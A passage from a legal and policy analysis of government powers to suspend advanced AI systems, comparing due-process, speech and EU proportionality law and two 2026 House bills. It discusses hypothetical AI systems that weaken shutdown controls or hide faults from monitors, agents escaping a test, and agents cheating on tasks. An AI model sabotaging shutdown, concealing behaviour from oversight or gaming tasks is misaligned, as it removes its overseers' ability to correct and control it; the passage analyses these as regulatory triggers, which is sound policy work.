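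Lawmakers could pay suspended developers more than the Constitution requires. If they compensated every suspended developer, the cost might make officials hesitate to stop a dangerous system. A better rule would compensate developers only for delays that officials caused, which would give the government a reason to hire testers promptly.

### Is a suspension censorship?

A chatbot produces words, so its developer may argue that suspending it restricts free speech. American courts are very suspicious of prior restraints, which are government orders that forbid speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards.

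In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required cinemas to get a state board's approval before showing a film. The Court held that a censor who wanted to stop a film had to go to court quickly and prove that the Constitution did not protect it. Any ban before the judge ruled had to be brief, and the judge had to rule promptly. A government that suspended a chatbot because of its political answers would, and should, have great difficulty meeting those requirements.

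Courts have not yet settled whether a model's answers count as speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to decide that a chatbot's output is speech. But the judge let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. That seems a stronger argument than giving rights to the output itself, because users have an obvious interest in being able to read the answers.

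The government's best reply comes from *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). Congress had required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The Supreme Court assumed that the law affected free speech but upheld it, because the government wanted to stop China from collecting data on 170 million American users, regardless of what they said. The government could similarly argue that it was suspending System B because of disabled off switches, regardless of the system's opinions.

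The comparison is imperfect because Congress debated the TikTok law and gave the owner 270 days to sell, whereas one official could suspend System B overnight. The Court also stressed that its ruling was narrow. If officials demanded changes to a chatbot's political answers before letting it return, they could no longer claim to be indifferent to what it said.

A developer may have an easier claim if officials suspended its system to punish the company for its public statements, which are certainly speech. The California judge accepted such a claim in the Pentagon dispute, partly because the government's announcements contained hostile language about Anthropic. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), published on the day of the Washington ruling, attributes the Pentagon's decision to Anthropic's refusal of contract terms rather than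 its speech. The two explanations are hard to separate when a company publicly explains why it won't sign. Written evidence from before the quarrel would help an honest government show that it would have issued the order anyway.

### Proportionality in European law

The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives a company the right to be heard before an EU body decides against it, to see its file and to be told the reasons for the decision. EU courts also require restrictions to be proportionate. A suspension must be able to reduce the danger, there must be no milder measure that would work equally well, and the harm it does must not be excessive.

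European proportionality review gives System B's developer an argument that American due process mostly doesn't. Suppose officials hold a prompt and fair hearing, then suspend System B completely, even though human review of its shutdown code would have been just as safe. An American judge who looked only at the procedure might find nothing wrong, but a European judge could strike the order down as disproportionate.

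Under the precautionary principle, EU law also allows officials to act before a danger is fully proved. In December 1998, the EU banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers fed to animals to make them grow faster. Officials feared that bacteria would become resistant to it and that the resistance would spread to people. The EU's scientific advisers had found no immediate risk, and the drug company Pfizer challenged the ban, but the court upheld it in 2002 under that principle (*Pfizer Animal Health v Council*, case T-13/99).

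But the court required officials to have a scientific assessment as thorough as the circumstances allowed. They could not ban a product over a purely hypothetical risk or insist on zero risk, and they could disagree with their advisers only if they had scientific reasons of comparable quality. The Commission also had to re-examine the ban by the end of 2000. EU food law similarly requires officials to review provisional measures within a reasonable time.

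The weakened programs would be a scientific basis for suspending System B, though officials would still have to assess how often the fault occurs and what harm it could do. Nobody can prove that System B is aligned, but that is true of every leading model, so it would be much closer to the hypothetical risk that the court rejected.

European law also becomes stricter after the first emergency. In a 2011 case about the frozen assets of an Iranian opposition group, the EU's highest court accepted that officials could freeze assets without warning, because the owner might otherwise move the money. To keep the assets frozen, officials no longer needed surprise, so they had to disclose the new evidence and hear the group first. The same rule would be sensible for AI. Officials might have to suspend System B without notice in February, but they could not use the same reason to renew the order without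 notice in May.

When EU authorities rely on secret evidence, the courts can ask to see it and decide whether the secrecy is justified. If it is, officials may have to give the person affected a summary. This goes further than *Ralls*, which entitles a company only to the unclassified material.

But the courts can be very slow. Pfizer sued in January 1999, failed to get the ban paused that June, and didn't get a judgment until September 2002.

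### What can users claim?

People who rely on System B may lose as much as its developer, but American law gives them few ways to challenge the order. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the government withdrew funding from a nursing home, and its elderly residents faced having to move. The Supreme Court ruled that the residents had no constitutional right to a hearing, because the government had acted against the home and harmed them only indirectly. A court would probably apply the same reasoning to System B's customers.

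Compensation is just as unlikely. During the First World War, the US government requisitioned a steel company's entire output. Omnia, a customer with a contract to buy some of that steel cheaply, sued for its lost profit. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the Supreme Court ruled that the government had taken the steel but not the contract, so it owed Omnia nothing.

Users can seek a remedy under their contract with the developer, but a government order usually excuses a company from providing a service that the order forbids. Many contracts also let the developer suspend the service and limit what it owes users. Users may still get a refund for the time they had no access.

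A speech claim is more promising for chatbot users. Video creators joined the case against the TikTok law, and the Supreme Court considered their arguments but ruled against them. In the EU, most users would struggle to challenge a Commission order directly, because they must show that it affects them in a way that sets them apart from everyone else.

These limits are reasonable because officials could never suspend System B quickly if each of its thousands of customers could demand a separate hearing. But users often know things that neither the developer nor the government does, such as which hospital has no backup. Officials should let users apply for temporary exemptions and describe the harm a suspension would cause at the main hearing, even if users have no right to stop the order. An exemption might let a hospital keep using System B for two weeks while its engineers check every change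 by hand.

### A checklist of minimum safeguards

The rules for coal mines show that an emergency order can be both quick and specific. Under the Code of Virginia, an order that stops surface mining must describe the violation, the repair required, the time allowed for it and the part of the mine it covers. The order expires within 30 days unless officials hold an informal public hearing.

AI systems need a somewhat longer list:

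| Minimum safeguard | Reason |
|---|---|
| A written order that sets out the evidence, what it covers and the condition for return | A developer can't answer an accusation or repair a fault that nobody has described. |
| Notice and a chance to reply first, unless even a short delay would be dangerous | A quick reply can correct a factual mistake before it does any harm. |
| An independent check of the evidence within the first few weeks | Without something like a grand jury's charge, the government is relying on its own opinion. |
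| A hearing within about three weeks and a written decision within about seven, before someone who didn't issue the order | A later decision may come after the model has lost most of its commercial value. |
| An expiry date, with a new hearing and up-to-date evidence before any renewal | Officials shouldn't be able to extend an emergency by doing nothing. |
| Access to the unclassified evidence and a summary of the rest, with a judge able to read everything | Officials could otherwise hide a weak case behind a claim of secrecy. |
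| A court that can examine the evidence and quickly pause all or part of the order | Winning after five months may be worthless to the developer. |
| Limits on the order's scope, with exceptions for testing and repair | Officials shouldn't stop harmless uses or prevent the work that could end the suspension. |
| Temporary exemptions for users who would suffer serious harm | These users have little chance of getting compensation later. |

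## Two bills that would create a power to suspend

On 23 July 2026, members of the US House of Representatives introduced two bills that would create a suspension power specifically for AI. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would give it to the Secretary of Commerce, and the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would give it to the Secretary of Homeland Security. The FRONTIER Act sets strict conditions for suspending a model and has fairly careful procedures. The Kill Switch Act would be much easier to use, and an order under it might last indefinitely.

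### More than 50 people or $1 billion

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The section covers models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, whatever the size of the company. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

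The model must also contribute to the incident in one of three ways. It could give help that isn't publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon. It could, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it could evade the control of its developer or user.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk" and doesn't specify how soon the disaster itself must be expected. This is a weaker requirement than the coal-mining law's, under which a danger was imminent only if it could be expected to hurt people before anyone could fix it. "Material" presumably rules out very small chances, but the bill doesn't give a probability, so it's unclear whether a 1 in 5,000 chance of disaster each day would be enough.

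Anthropic pointed out in June that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. This was its best argument, but it might have struggled to use it under this bill. The bill excludes information available elsewhere in much the same form, unless the other source is a general-purpose AI model. Anthropic would have to argue that help from several public chatbots is already "publicly available". That is a reasonable argument, but the government could reply that the exclusion was written to defeat it.

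### The first 135 days

The Secretary would first issue a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgement that the danger exists. The developer would normally get notice beforehand, with a chance to respond and repair the fault. If the danger is too urgent for that, the Secretary would have to explain why in writing and promptly offer the developer a chance to repair the fault after the order is issued. Every order would have to describe the danger, the restrictions and the criteria for lifting them.

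Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on System B's developer on 1 February, and everyone uses all the time the bill allows:

| Day | Date | What happens | What the developer can contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 February | The provisional order takes effect | It can apply to have the order lifted, but can't ask a court to review the evidence |
| 10 | 11 February | The developer asks for a hearing | Whether adequate evidence supports the order |
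| 40 | 13 March | The Secretary has held the hearing and decides | Nothing new until there is a final order |
| 45 | 18 March | The Secretary issues a final order, or the provisional one lapses | The final order, in federal court |
| 135 | 16 June | The final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it | The renewal, in federal court |

At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill doesn't define this phrase, but federal contracting rules have used it to mean enough information to support a reasonable belief. That is a suitable standard for the first few weeks. The Secretary may choose an officer to run the hearing but makes the final decision on an order the Secretary issued.

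The developer is entitled to all the information behind the order, with no exception for classified evidence. This is broader than the disclosure required in *Ralls*, which covered only unclassified material. But the bill sets no deadline for disclosure before the hearing, so the developer might first see the information there.

The deadlines put pressure on officials, because the Secretary can issue a final order only after the hearing is decided and while the provisional order is still in force. If the decision isn't ready by day 45, System B can return, and the Secretary can't issue another provisional order unless the facts are materially different. The provisional order can also end before day 45, since it lapses seven days after the decision if no final order replaces it.

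The developer can apply at any time to have the order lifted, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. If System B's developer finishes a repair and applies on 1 April, it could have an answer by 15 April. The Secretary can quickly reject a repeat application that contains nothing new.

Each renewal lasts up to 90 days and requires a new finding of danger, but no new hearing. Three renewals would keep System B off for more than a year. The bill is right not to limit the number of renewals, because a limit could end the suspension of a model that might still kill thousands of people. The lack of a new hearing is harder to defend, because by day 135 the testers may have learned a great deal that the developer has had no chance to answer. By then, Fable 5 would also have lost 92% of the 147 days it had left before Fable 5.2.

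### When a judge can step in

Under the FRONTIER Act, no court could review or pause a provisional order before the Secretary issued a final one. The only exception, in subsection (k)(7), is for claims that section 8, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. A developer could therefore argue immediately that Congress had no right to create this power. It is less clear whether a developer could also argue immediately that the Secretary had used a valid power to punish it for criticising the President, because the government would say that a complaint about one order has to wait until the final order.

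If the Secretary lifts a provisional order before making it final, there may never be a final order to challenge in court. The June order lasted only 18 days. Under the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic would have received written reasons and criteria for lifting the order, neither of which it got in June, but a judge might never have examined the evidence. The public might not have seen the order either, since the bill requires the Secretary to publish final orders but not provisional ones. Congressional committees would have received a copy within three days.

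Once an order is final, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which must set a schedule within 10 days. The judge can overturn the order if it is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion", or otherwise unlawful. Under this test, the judge considers whether the Secretary had a rational basis for the decision, and may have to uphold it even if they would have decided differently.

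The developer may also struggle to get a court to pause the order quickly. Judges often pause a government decision because the challenger will probably win, but this bill seems to require the judge to find the order unlawful first. Violating the order in the meantime could bring penalties of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who does so wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

The bill would also make section 8 the only way for federal officials, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This rule might have prevented the June order, but Lutnick based that order on the risk that the models would reach foreign military intelligence services. A future Secretary could claim that such a risk is a different ground, and a court would have to decide whether fear of catastrophe was a substantial part of the reason for the restriction.

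### What would trigger the Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security act after a "covered incident". Unlike the FRONTIER Act, it requires something to have already happened. There are four kinds of covered incident, all of which must occur outside structured testing:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
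- The system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

Only the second kind requires any harm. The fourth is very broad and close to a definition of misalignment. Even the best-behaved agents sometimes cheat on tasks in tests. If one cheated while working for a customer, officials could say it had pursued an unintended goal. They could then act against almost any leading model they chose. Their main constraint would be that the action must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident.

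The financial thresholds may make the bill much narrower than its sponsors want. It applies to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, and to companies that made at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. Fable 5 went on sale in June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. If "such technology" means the particular system, the bill would not cover most leading models until newer ones had replaced them. A court might instead count revenue from all the company's large AI systems. The Secretary would have to update these definitions by rule within 90 days and could settle the question in that rule.

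Ted Lieu, one of the two sponsors, called the bill urgent because of a model that had "gone rogue and escaped its guardrails", according to Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*. But the bill might not cover the break-in at Hugging Face, which began in a test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) adds that the test used a model OpenAI had not released, while the bill covers systems offered to third parties. The bill exempts red-teaming, or adversarial testing, which it defines as taking place in a controlled environment. Officials could argue that the test stopped being controlled when the agents got out. That seems right, but the bill also exempts "other structured testing" without defining it. Lieu could remove this doubt by adding that the testing exemption ends when a system affects anyone outside the test.

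### Two days to object and no end date

A developer would have 48 hours after a Kill Switch Act order to ask the Secretary to reconsider. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request is denied. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the developer prevails if an official misses the final deadline. The Kill Switch Act provides for no hearing and gives the developer no right to see the evidence.

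The developer has 60 days to ask the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, to review the order. It could go to court on the first day, whereas under the FRONTIER Act it might have to wait up to 45 days. But the bill doesn't require the court to rule quickly, and the same court took more than five months to decide Anthropic's Pentagon case.

The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no condition for the system's return, so a suspension could be open-ended. Suppose officials order System B off on 1 February. The developer expects to repair it within weeks and decides not to sue. The repair takes until 15 April, after the 60-day deadline for court review has passed. The bill gives the developer no formal way to ask for the order to be lifted and doesn't require the Secretary to answer an informal request. The developer could argue that a complete shutdown is no longer proportionate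 and perhaps sue under general administrative law. A cautious lawyer would therefore challenge every order within the 60 days, even if the developer and officials were cooperating well.

After an order, the developer must preserve the system's weights and records and tell users how the order might affect them. Officials must then check that the developer has obeyed, which for System B would mean confirming that it was off. The bill requires no other verification, so nobody would have to find out whether the system was safe to turn back on.

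### Systems A, B and C under both bills

We assume that all three systems are large enough for both bills to cover them, though a system built only to run a power grid might well be too small.

| System | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| A, which caused a fatal blackout | Probably not, unless it evaded control | Yes |
| B, which weakens shutdown controls | Possibly | Yes |
| C, whose filter lets hackers through | Yes, if the hacking help could cause a catastrophe | Probably not, unless the misuse does enormous damage |

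System A clearly caused a covered incident under the Kill Switch Act, because it killed forty people through conduct that nobody intended. A proportionate order might limit the system to forecasting demand.

The FRONTIER Act applies to the risk of a future incident, and another blackout could easily kill or injure more than 50 people. But the incident must also involve a weapon, a crime or an escape from control, and a blackout caused by a faulty sensor involves none of these. Officials who don't know why System A cut the power would struggle to show that the next blackout would be different. They would have a better case if System A had resisted engineers who tried to restore the power that night. So although the bill was written for catastrophes, it would probably not cover System A, the only one of the three systems that has killed anyone.

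System B fits the Kill Switch Act closely, since the Act lists subverting a shutdown mechanism as an example of loss of control. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could say that System B is evading its users' control, but they would also have to connect this to a possible catastrophe. They would have a case if the weakened programs ran chemical plants, but not if the programs only edited photos.

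The FRONTIER Act suits System C well, as long as the hacking help is dangerous enough and isn't available elsewhere. The Secretary could prohibit the chatbot only while it lacks a specified safeguard, so it could return as soon as its developer repaired the filter. The Kill Switch Act is a poor fit because System C has no unintended goal. It might apply if hackers used the chatbot to do $100 million of damage, but a suspension would then come too late to prevent that damage.

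The bills would also conflict if Congress passed both as written. The FRONTIER Act would prevent officials from using any other law against an imminent catastrophic risk unless that law expressly mentioned section 8, and the Kill Switch Act doesn't mention it. Homeland Security could still act on smaller incidents but might lose its power in the most dangerous cases.

### How the bills compare with the checklist

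The FRONTIER Act provides several of the minimum safeguards for a suspension with no end date, while the Kill Switch Act provides very few:

| Safeguard | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Written order with evidence and a condition for return | Yes, though a provisional order needs only a preliminary basis | No |
| Notice and a chance to reply first | Yes, except in an emergency | No |
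| Independent check of the evidence | Not required | Not required |
| Prompt hearing before someone who didn't issue the order | Decision by day 40, but the Secretary makes it | No hearing |
| Expiry date and a new hearing before renewal | Expiry date, but no new hearing | Neither |
| Access to the evidence | Yes, at the hearing | No |
| A court that can quickly pause the order | Only after a final order | Available at once, but with no deadline for the court |
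| Limited scope, with exceptions for testing and repair | Allowed, but not required | Must be proportionate, with no stated exception for repair |
| Temporary exemptions for users | Possible, but users have no right to apply | No procedure |

The most serious gap in the FRONTIER Act is that it requires no independent check on the Secretary. The Secretary must prepare a technical assessment before making a full finding, but only if the Commerce Department has already published relevant methods. The Secretary must also consult the new Under Secretary for AI Security, but would have appointed that person and can overrule them. A referral from a verification organisation would help, but the Secretary can act without one.

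### Unverified alignment is not a trigger

Neither bill would let officials suspend a system only because nobody has verified its alignment. But the bills differ greatly in how they would treat that uncertainty once a system was suspended.

Suppose System B has been off for six months. Its developer has repaired the known fault, but testers can't tell whether the system has learned to hide it. To renew a FRONTIER Act order, the Secretary must find that System B still presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and the lack of a certificate isn't enough to show that. The Secretary can still cite the weakened programs and any signs of concealment as evidence.

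The Secretary could still make "verified as aligned" the condition for lifting the order, since the bill doesn't require that developers be able to meet the conditions. That condition alone couldn't keep System B off forever, because the Secretary must also lift the order if the imminent risk has gone, and the order lapses without a new finding. But after the first hearing, the Secretary only has to persuade a judge that the finding is reasonable, which may not be very difficult on such a technical subject.

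Under the Kill Switch Act, an incident in January would still be grounds for keeping System B suspended in July, and officials wouldn't need to show that the system remained dangerous. They could refuse to let it return until someone verified its alignment, and they would never have to defend that condition in a new finding. Although the bill doesn't mention verification, in practice it could keep a system off until its developer proved that the system was aligned, which nobody can currently do.

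This would be fairly easy to fix. The Kill Switch Act rightly treats sabotage of shutdown controls as a warning, even before anyone gets hurt. Lawmakers could keep that trigger, require a real danger of serious harm, and add the FRONTIER Act's expiry dates and criteria for returning a system to service.

### From a 300-page draft to the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, based the FRONTIER Act on the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft they had released in early June. The nearly 300-page draft also covered subjects such as school education and labour statistics. It would have stopped states, for three years, from enforcing laws that specifically regulated the development of AI models.

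Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes opposition to the bill from industry, civil society and labour groups. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against its limits on state laws, according to Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank.

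Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, called the draft the best federal framework proposed so far for the most advanced AI, but "net-negative as written" because it would override so many state laws. Bullock argued that the government should start building expertise now, because it can't do so in a few months once a crisis arrives. Building expertise early is especially important for a suspension power, because a Secretary without experienced staff has to choose between trusting the developer and shutting down a model on a hunch.

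Bullock also noticed that the draft did not clearly require a company to act if an auditor found its precautions inadequate. None of the main safety provisions that Bullock describes would have let officials suspend a model. The emergency power therefore seems to have been added during the seven weeks of revision that followed, a period that included the June order against Anthropic.

Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had opposed the draft, endorsed the revised bill, according to a press release on Capitol Releases. King reports that Bullock called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Bullock was praising the whole bill, including its audits and reporting rules, so Bullock doesn't necessarily agree with every part of section 8.

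### Too weak or too strong?

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act can argue that the government is already restricting models without clear rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, claims in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the Trump administration regularly blocks releases "based on unspecified criteria". If so, a statute with published criteria would limit officials as well as developers. King likes that the bill leaves routine assessments to outside experts and has the Commerce Department intervene only when a catastrophe is imminent.

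Others think the power is too narrow. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* argues that the government would learn about many incidents but could act only on large ones. Developers would have to report several kinds of incident that hadn't hurt anyone, such as a loss of control, but the Secretary couldn't suspend the model unless more than 50 people or $1 billion of property were at risk. The criticism is fair in cases like System B, where early signs may be the best chance to prevent a disaster. But a lower threshold would also make political abuse easier, so lawmakers would do better to allow small restrictions after small incidents and reserve full suspensions for the worst dangers.

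King wants the government to be able to lower the 10²⁶ threshold, which the bill only allows it to raise. Developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less computing power. A model just below the threshold could be as dangerous as one above it, but section 8 wouldn't apply to it.

ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill still overrides some state laws and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. The lack of a reporting channel could seriously weaken the suspension power, because an engineer who sees System B hiding its behaviour from the company's monitors may know about the danger months before any official does. The limits on state law matter less here, because states could still enforce general laws that don't target AI developers, such as those California relies on in its suit against OpenAI.

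The Kill Switch Act has attracted the opposite complaint. *Skynet Panic or Power Grab* (Charles, 2026) warns in its headline that the bill would let the government shut down AI "on a whim". This exaggerates, because officials could act only in response to an incident, and their response would have to be proportionate. But the bill defines an incident so broadly, and requires so little procedure, that a determined Secretary could come uncomfortably close.

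### Where the bills stand

Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. Six House members, three from each party, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which went to the committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space, and Technology. The Kill Switch Act was still in the Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast. AI legislation has generally moved slowly. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

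Lieu wants Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act before its term ends. On 18 November, House Democrats, who will control the House from January, elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest position. His Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, helps lead a new caucus on AI safety. Seven of its 26 founding members are Republicans, despite the White House's opposition to regulating AI (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*).

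The dispute over state laws may delay the FRONTIER Act. Lieu has said he would reject a bill that stops states from setting stricter standards. On 19 November, Trahan published a revised summary under which states could keep laws more protective than the federal one. But a week later, Broadband Breakfast reported that no new bill text had followed.

On the same day, three other House members released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises "targeted emergency authority" against models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". This bill has no published text either, so nobody can yet tell how long an order would last or what would end it.

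If Congress hasn't passed these bills by 3 January 2027, when its term ends, their supporters will have to introduce them again.
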